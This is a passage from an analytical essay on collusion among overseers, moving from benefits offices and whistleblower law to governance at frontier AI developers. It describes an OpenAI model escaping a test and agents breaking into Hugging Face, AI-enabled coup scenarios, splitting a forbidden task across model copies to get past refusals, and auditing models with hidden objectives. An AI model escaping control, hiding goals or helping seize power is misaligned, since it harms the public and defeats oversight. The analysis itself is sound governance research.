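The biggest difference between cartels and an office is that in a cartel a firm confesses, while in an office one person does. A firm like MAN has lawyers and can go on selling trucks. An officer has to face colleagues who may have been his friends for years, and he may never work in the field again.

### Cheap exits and false accusations

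Immunity makes collusion less risky to try. If the three officers all rush to confess and each is equally likely to be first, their average penalty falls from €100,000 to about €67,000. For two officers it falls to €50,000. To keep the average at €100,000, the authorities would have to raise the penalty for those who aren't first to €150,000 in a group of three and €200,000 in a pair. In some theoretical models, generous leniency can encourage cartels for this reason. Miller's results suggest that leniency deterred cartels on balance in the United States, but American cartel penalties are severe. An office that usually gives only a written warning has little to offer in exchange for a confession.

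If officers can still get full immunity after an auditor has asked for their files, they can collude until then and lose very little. An office could reserve full immunity for those who come forward before anyone else suspects the scheme, and offer a reduced penalty to those who report later.

Another risk is that people will make false accusations, especially for money. A participant has some reason not to, because he would have to implicate himself, but a colleague with a grudge has no such deterrent. But Idowu and colleagues cite American experience, mainly in financial regulation, which suggests that paying informants a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of high-quality tips. Under such schemes an informant usually earns nothing unless the case ends in a penalty, so he has little financial reason to invent a story. As with the rewards for approvers discussed earlier,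 this works less well when the accusation concerns a matter of judgement.

The office can limit the harm by treating a tip as a reason to look rather than as proof. If a tip names a pair of officers, the statistical test described earlier needs about four months of data instead of ten, because the reviewer no longer has to screen everyone. A blind rereading of some of the caseworker's files could then clear or expose him, and the office wouldn't have to suspend him in the meantime.

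### The price of speaking up

If reporting costs the officer €60,000 instead of €10,000, immunity is worthwhile only when the chance of exposure exceeds 67%. A colleague who took no part gains nothing from immunity, so the likely cost of reporting may determine whether they report.

Employees of AI companies can risk a great deal by speaking out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the dismissal.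 She denies the discrimination. Neither case involved an allegation of collusion between overseers, but the second shows how hard it can be for an outsider to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline.

Whistleblower laws try to reduce the harm to people who report, mostly by forbidding employers to punish them. Three of these laws matter most for people who work with AI.

In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to infringements of the Act. California passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which regulates frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect people across the United States, but Congress has not passed it.

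| | EU: Article 87 and the Directive | California: SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Pending |
| Who may report | Staff, contractors, job applicants and former staff, in public offices and companies | Employees of frontier developers; only some of them for dangers that break no law | Current and former employees and contractors of businesses, whether they build AI or use it |
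| What they may report | Breaches of the Act, including acts that defeat its purpose | Breaches of law, and dangers from a "catastrophic risk" | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security gaps that could let someone steal advanced AI, and failures to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" |

### Would these laws cover a decision that looks lawful?

If a colleague has good reason to think somebody paid the caseworker, she can often report it as a crime. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report crimes in any industry, and Germany's version of the EU rules also covers crimes. Her position is weaker if she believes he refuses claims out of spite or to please a politician, because he may have broken no law that she could name.

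The EU Directive comes closest to covering technically compliant abuse, because its definition of a breach includes acts that look lawful but defeat the purpose of the rules. The human oversight rules in Article 14 of the AI Act exist to reduce risks to people's health, safety and rights, and a caseworker who uses an override to harm somebody arguably defeats that purpose. But most offices won't be subject to those rules until December 2027. Until then, a colleague who reported him would have to rely on another EU law, such as the GDPR if he had looked up a neighbour's file, or on broader protection in her country.

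SB 53 applies to frontier AI developers, not benefits offices, and protects any of their employees who report violations of the law. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, these include failing to follow the safety framework that large developers must publish, or making misleading statements about it. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. That danger must involve a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. LawAI notes that it is unclear how many employees are covered, and that contractors aren't, although developers often hire them to test models for dangers. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments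 narrowed the group of covered employees.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also a poor fit for corrupt overseers. A cyberattack or theft by a model counts only if it happens with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". As LawAI notes, an attack that a person directs falls outside the definition, however large. An employee could still report the attack as a crime.

Suppose two members of a developer's safety team agree to accept a test result they know is misleading, because a delay would cost them their bonuses. If the company announces that it followed its framework, the announcement may be misleading, and any employee can report it. But if the framework left the decision to their judgement and the danger is below the threshold, a colleague who reports them probably has no protection under SB 53.

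The proposed federal act has a lower threshold for danger. It protects anyone who reasonably believes that an employer has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law forbids the conduct. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap in existing law with the OpenAI model that escaped from a cybersecurity test and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who warned the government beforehand. A colleague could report the two safety team members more easily under this act than under SB 53. A handful of unjust refusals at a private insurer would probably not qualify, unless they broke a federal law or endangered public health.

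The act's prospects are uncertain. In June 2026 its sponsors filed a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In September Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass the act by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate had not begun to debate its defence bill by then. If neither the act nor the amendment passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce the act again. California's law may change too, because another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state safety laws for the most capable models with federal rules, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

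### Designing a channel that colluders can't close

All three laws protect reports to an outside authority as well as internal ones. This matters in the benefits office, where a report to the complaints officer would go to a member of the scheme. An internal channel should therefore lead to somebody outside the unit and automatically exclude anyone the report names. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, but not with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

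Whoever receives the report also needs the power to act on it. LawAI warns that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. In an office, the recipient should at least be able to copy the logs and reopen files without asking the manager.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously. Anonymity protects a colleague better than a participant, because if one of only three people who know about a scheme reports it, each of the other two has just two suspects. Investigators can help hide the report by taking the caseworker's files as part of what looks like a routine sample. A secure mailbox would let them ask the reporter questions without learning her name. The law should also protect her if her name gets out. Under SB 53, a covered employee may use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there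 is a danger, but she can claim protection from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that an honest employee with weak evidence could use the channel properly and still have no retaliation claim.

People may stop reporting, or go to the press, if they hear nothing back. Large developers in California have to give the reporter monthly updates on their investigation. The EU Directive requires organisations to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. A useful answer would include what somebody checked, for example that a reviewer from another district reread 20 of the caseworker's refusals. The reporter might then notice if the investigators had looked at the wrong files.

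The three laws restrict how an employer may react to a report, but none gives a participant immunity for his own part in the scheme, so he can still be dismissed or prosecuted for what he did before reporting. An office could promise in advance that the first participant to come forward will keep his job if he stops taking part, hands over his evidence, gives up any bribe and helps to identify the people he harmed. The offer should exclude anyone who pressured others into joining, as competition authorities do with firms that coerced other members of a cartel. It would appeal most to someone like the junior approver who signed because her manager told her to.

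Only prosecutors can promise not to bring charges, so the office would need their agreement before it announced the scheme. Without that agreement, a participant who confessed would keep his salary but might still receive a criminal fine. If that fine were a quarter of the full penalty, confessing would leave him better off only if he put his chance of being exposed at nearly 50% or higher.

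## What changes when the officers run the company that builds the AI?

A benefits office can promise leniency to a colluder who confesses, because someone above the group can keep that promise. A caseworker there has a manager and a director, and tribunals and prosecutors are independent of both. At a frontier developer, the colluders may be the people at the top. They can rewrite rules that a caseworker would have to evade, and they may choose who checks the company's compliance.

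### Who has to agree

The leaders of an AI company decide which risks to accept in its safety policy, what instructions and training its models receive, when to release a model, and who reviews these choices. Executives normally make such decisions about their products, and the law mostly allows this.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes enough about its procedures to show how many people it takes to make some of these decisions. The table is based on the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of implementing the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who own no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its directors.

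| Decision | Who must agree | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the risks of a model and going ahead | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A Risk Report every three to six months, with some passages removed |
| Going ahead mainly because competitors' models pose similar risks anyway | The same two, the board and the Trust | The same, with an analysis of competitors |
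| Changing the policy | The chief executive and the officer propose it, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust | The new version and a record of the changes |
| Choosing an outside reviewer for a Risk Report | The company, after consulting the board, and the Trust | The reviewer's findings, without confidential details |

Two people, the chief executive and the officer, are enough to approve an ordinary decision to go ahead. If the chief executive could also replace the officer, one person would be enough, as with the manager who obtained both signatures on a refusal. Changing the policy takes more people. On an imaginary board of seven that includes the chief executive but not the officer, it would take four directors and the officer. The people who draft a Risk Report can also influence how many people must approve it, because someone has to judge whether the comparison with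 competitors plays "a major role" in the decision.

One decision at a developer also reaches far more people than one in the benefits office. When the analyst lowered the threshold for 2,000 claimants, a reviewer could compare them with the other 38,000. If a developer changes a chatbot's instructions for everyone, there are no unaffected users to compare. The reviewer can only compare the chatbot with its past behaviour, and for that she needs a fixed set of questions and a record of the old answers. She would notice a broad change quickly, because she can ask the same question thousands of times. But if the change affects only conversations about one company or one election candidate, she may never think to ask about that company or candidate.

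### An unauthorised change and an authorised one

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began mentioning claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each user's message. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South Africa race relations freakout*, the change happened at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

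xAI already had a review process for changes to prompts, but whoever made this one had got around it. The company promised additional checks and began to publish Grok's prompts. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out.

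Anthropic's change to its safety policy in February 2026 was authorised and public. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers it currently impossible to protect a model from theft by the most capable states. One executive also said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid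 slowing development*.

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company still promises to delay a highly capable model if necessary to contain catastrophic risk, as long as it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Anthropic's version list shows three more revisions by the end of May, and a fourth followed in July. Not all the revisions gave the executives more freedom. In February they only had to consult the Trust about outside reviewers, but by July they needed its approval.

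Somebody at xAI broke the company's rules, while Anthropic's leaders followed theirs. An outsider can tell from this who had the authority to act, but not why they acted. An employee who bypasses a review may be a saboteur, or may think he is doing what his boss wants. Directors who approve a weaker safety policy may believe the old one was unworkable, want to release products sooner, or both. They would probably publish the same reasons in each case. Nothing in these sources suggests that Anthropic's leaders acted in bad faith. Outsiders can check some of their reasons, such as the slow pace of legislation, but confirming that a reason is true doesn't show that it persuaded the board.

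Records from before the decision would be better evidence. The official explanation would be more convincing if staff had called the old thresholds unworkable long before any model came near those limits than if the complaints began when a threshold seemed likely to delay a product. Only insiders, a court or a reviewer with access to the company's files could check this.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification when they make a material change to their safety framework. The people whose motives are in question write this justification themselves, as a police officer does when typing a reason into a search log. The law also holds a developer only to the framework it has published, so executives can avoid violating the framework by changing it first.

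When a company publishes its model's prompts, outsiders can see some changes directly. In July 2025, anyone could read a new instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which xAI withdrew after Grok posted antisemitic comments. But the company also shapes the model's answers earlier, when it chooses training data and decides which answers to reward, and outsiders see little of those choices.

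### Doing without the many hands

Executives have traditionally needed employees to carry out their decisions, and employees can refuse or tell others. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle. Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, explains the argument in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

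Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and his attempt to seize power fails if enough of them refuse to help. AI systems that could do their work would let him replace the people who might refuse. Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly demand systems that obey only him. Someone inside a developer could train a model to serve him secretly, and that loyalty might spread if the model helped train its successors or an army bought it. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers before anyone else could do the same.

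In the terms used for the benefits office, AI shrinks the smallest sufficient group, which includes only people. Suppose, using invented figures, that an improper plan needs 20 employees and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If a model that never refuses can do the work of 17 of them, only three people have to agree, and the chance rises to 0.9^3, or about 73%.

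If the model had its own 10% chance of refusing, this would fall only to 66%, because 17 copies of one model, given the same request, would probably all make the same choice, whereas 17 people would decide separately. Replacing the people also removes 17 potential witnesses.

One objection is that a company would need a large lead over everyone else, because rivals and governments with systems almost as good could detect an attempt and resist it. Davidson and his co-authors reply that a developer whose AI automates AI research could pull ahead quickly, but nobody knows how large that lead would be or how long it would last. Companies also don't command armies. Until machines replace soldiers and police, executives would need armed people to obey them, so a head of state with a developer's help seems more dangerous than a developer alone.

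The leader would also have to trust his systems. One commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the report, argues that a person attempting such a coup would make it easy for misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers didn't intend) to take power for itself. He would have removed the people who could keep the systems under control. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but an incautious one who went ahead would put everyone in greater danger.

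AI could also make it harder for insiders to misuse their power. In February, Anthropic set a goal of keeping central records of all its critical development work and having AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. An AI reviewer could read every record, which no human team could do. But Anthropic calls such goals nonbinding. Executives who control the records could also decide what the reviewer sees and who receives its alerts.

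The prediction about coups is speculative, since nobody has carried one out this way and the historical evidence concerns coups by people. A more modest argument is that as models write more of a company's code and run more of its tests, fewer employees are in a position to notice that somebody has altered the training, or to refuse to help. This argument doesn't depend on armies or a decisive lead.

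### Boards that depend on the people they oversee

OpenAI's history shows that a board with the formal power to dismiss a chief executive can still fail to keep him out. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The employees and investors had no vote on the decision, but they could make it too damaging to the company for the board to uphold.

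OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. At the time, every member of the Foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee. A second board with nearly the same members adds little protection against collusion among them. Kolter's separate position is more useful, provided the committee receives accurate information and the rest of the Foundation's board lets it act.

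Anthropic's trustees are further removed from the executives. They choose their own successors, and they could use their power over board seats to replace directors who approved a policy in bad faith. But they can't veto the policy itself, and replacing directors takes time. Investors could also weaken the Trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

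Both boards also depend on executives for information. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide on a Risk Report before sending it to the board and the Trust. If they left something out, the trustees would be in a similar position to Australia's Ombudsman, who relied on officials for the legal advice behind Robodebt. The July policy partly addresses this by requiring Anthropic to arrange an outside review if the Trust asks for one. Staff can also report breaches of the policy, and at least one director must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer's own conduct.

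### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

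Anthropic had already used outside reviewers, but they worked mainly from what it sent them. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, reviewed part of the February 2026 Risk Report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. An embedded team can look for evidence that the company's staff didn't think to send or didn't want to send.

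Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had started to receive such access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. The table compares the two arrangements that have the most published detail. It draws on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (a Reuters story), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

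| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Office space, company hardware and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Excluded | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and in-depth talks with staff who lack prior approval unless OpenAI is told |
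| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Researchers criticised OpenAI's version as much narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety, and they said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from the promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

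The restrictions on conversations would matter a lot if executives were colluding. If an employee who lacks prior approval approaches Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who suspected a senior executive couldn't have that conversation without the company knowing. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

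Apollo, too, will examine models rather than executives. It will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Either team might find a suspicious training run, but neither is assigned to ask why an executive ordered it. METR has a broader role at Anthropic because it can report on incidents and practices as well as risks.

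Both companies choose their evaluators and can end or decline to renew the work, as the factories in Gujarat could with their auditors. Some organisations might resist the pressure this creates better than others. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks its role still looks like contract work, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. He welcomes the four agreements but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's promise.

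Evaluators' publication rights vary even within one company. Under Anthropic's first tier of access, which applies to the biosecurity group SecureBio, an evaluator needs the company's approval to publish, according to NDTV. That would let executives block an unwelcome report. The second tier doesn't require approval but still allows redactions, and the third, which applies to METR, adds access similar to an employee's.

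### The accord, the audit laws and the courts

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which describes four layers of checks. The companies agreed to have internal controls that monitor their models, an internal team that tests the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that follows up on the findings. The accord has no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also doesn't specify who the auditors are or what they must test.

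Executives could therefore weaken every layer without breaking a law. They hire the internal team, and they also hire the auditor unless the board does. The committee would offer more protection if its members could hire the auditor and meet her without executives present, but this would help only if those members were not part of the scheme.

By early December 2026 most of this was still planned. After a meeting with the administration, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same date. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, was created on 4 October and is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities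 120 days later, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its agreements with the four evaluators partly as a way to meet the accord. The accord thus seems to have encouraged some outside scrutiny already, although OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators before it signed.

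A law would be harder for executives to disable than a voluntary accord. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. Executives can't cancel a legal duty because an auditor is inconvenient, but they can still look for a lenient one if the company chooses and pays the auditor. Congress could also override the duty by passing the FRONTIER Act.

Two California bills from 2025 would regulate the auditors themselves. As introduced, SB 813 would have the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. Developers would then have a reason to seek certification, but also to choose the least demanding certifier, so the attorney general would have to be willing to withdraw approval from lenient ones. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with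 the state and let the public report their misconduct. An auditor caught lying for one client could then lose business with others. No developer has yet had an audit under any of these three measures.

Executives have much less influence over a public prosecutor or regulator. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The court has not yet ruled on the allegations, which don't describe collusion between executives. A lawsuit usually comes after the harm, but it can force a company to produce documents that an evaluator never saw. The plaintiffs in the humanities grants case learned about ChatGPT's role this way.

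### A model that refuses to help

If AI takes over the work of employees who might have refused an improper order, developers could train it to refuse as well. Anthropic takes this approach in its published constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. The company asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that people trying to seize power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic makes the request. Refusal is an absolute rule for the most extreme and flagrant attempts to seize control of a society, its armed forces or its economy. In lesser cases, Claude has to judge whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

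An executive who asked Claude to train a successor with a secret loyalty to him would fail these tests, because the plan depends on concealment. Drafting a new safety policy for the board is ordinary work, and Claude would have no good reason to refuse it. The executive could also split the forbidden task among several copies of the model. One could tidy a set of training examples, another could write instructions for grading answers, and a third could start the training run. Each would have as little information about the purpose as an approver who sees only a name, a risk score and a button.

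In a related proposal, *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when the people they work for order it. Otherwise those people could have "AI henchmen" loyal to them and unconstrained by law. The proposal has an advantage over a general test of legitimacy, because legislators and courts decide what the law forbids, rather than the developer. A law-following agent should refuse to conceal a bribe or break into a rival's computers. It would offer less protection against abuse that technically complies with the law, because it would have to discover the purpose behind an order that looks lawful, which even courts struggle to do.

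Refusal is also risky, because a model that resisted its developer whenever it suspected bad motives could resist an honest attempt to correct a fault in it. To avoid this, Anthropic's constitution lets Claude object or decline to take part, but asks it not to sabotage the work, deceive the people overseeing it or resist retraining. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or is training it without authority, it should stop helping and become passive. Otherwise, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say over its training and correction.

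Executives who act through those official processes can therefore change the model that is supposed to refuse them. They could rewrite the constitution, retrain Claude or use another model. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges having specialised models that don't fully fit it. Refusal is a better safeguard against customers, government officials and junior employees than against the people who control training. It could even increase those people's advantage. If everyone else's copy refuses to help seize power and only theirs will, they have the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors warn about.

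Changes to training therefore need checks of their own. A developer could require approval from someone outside the chief executive's chain of command before anyone changes when a model refuses, and embedded evaluators could test every version used internally as well as the public one. The evaluators would need more than chat access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The researchers had left the revealing documents in the training data, but executives with something to hide could give evaluators an incomplete copy.
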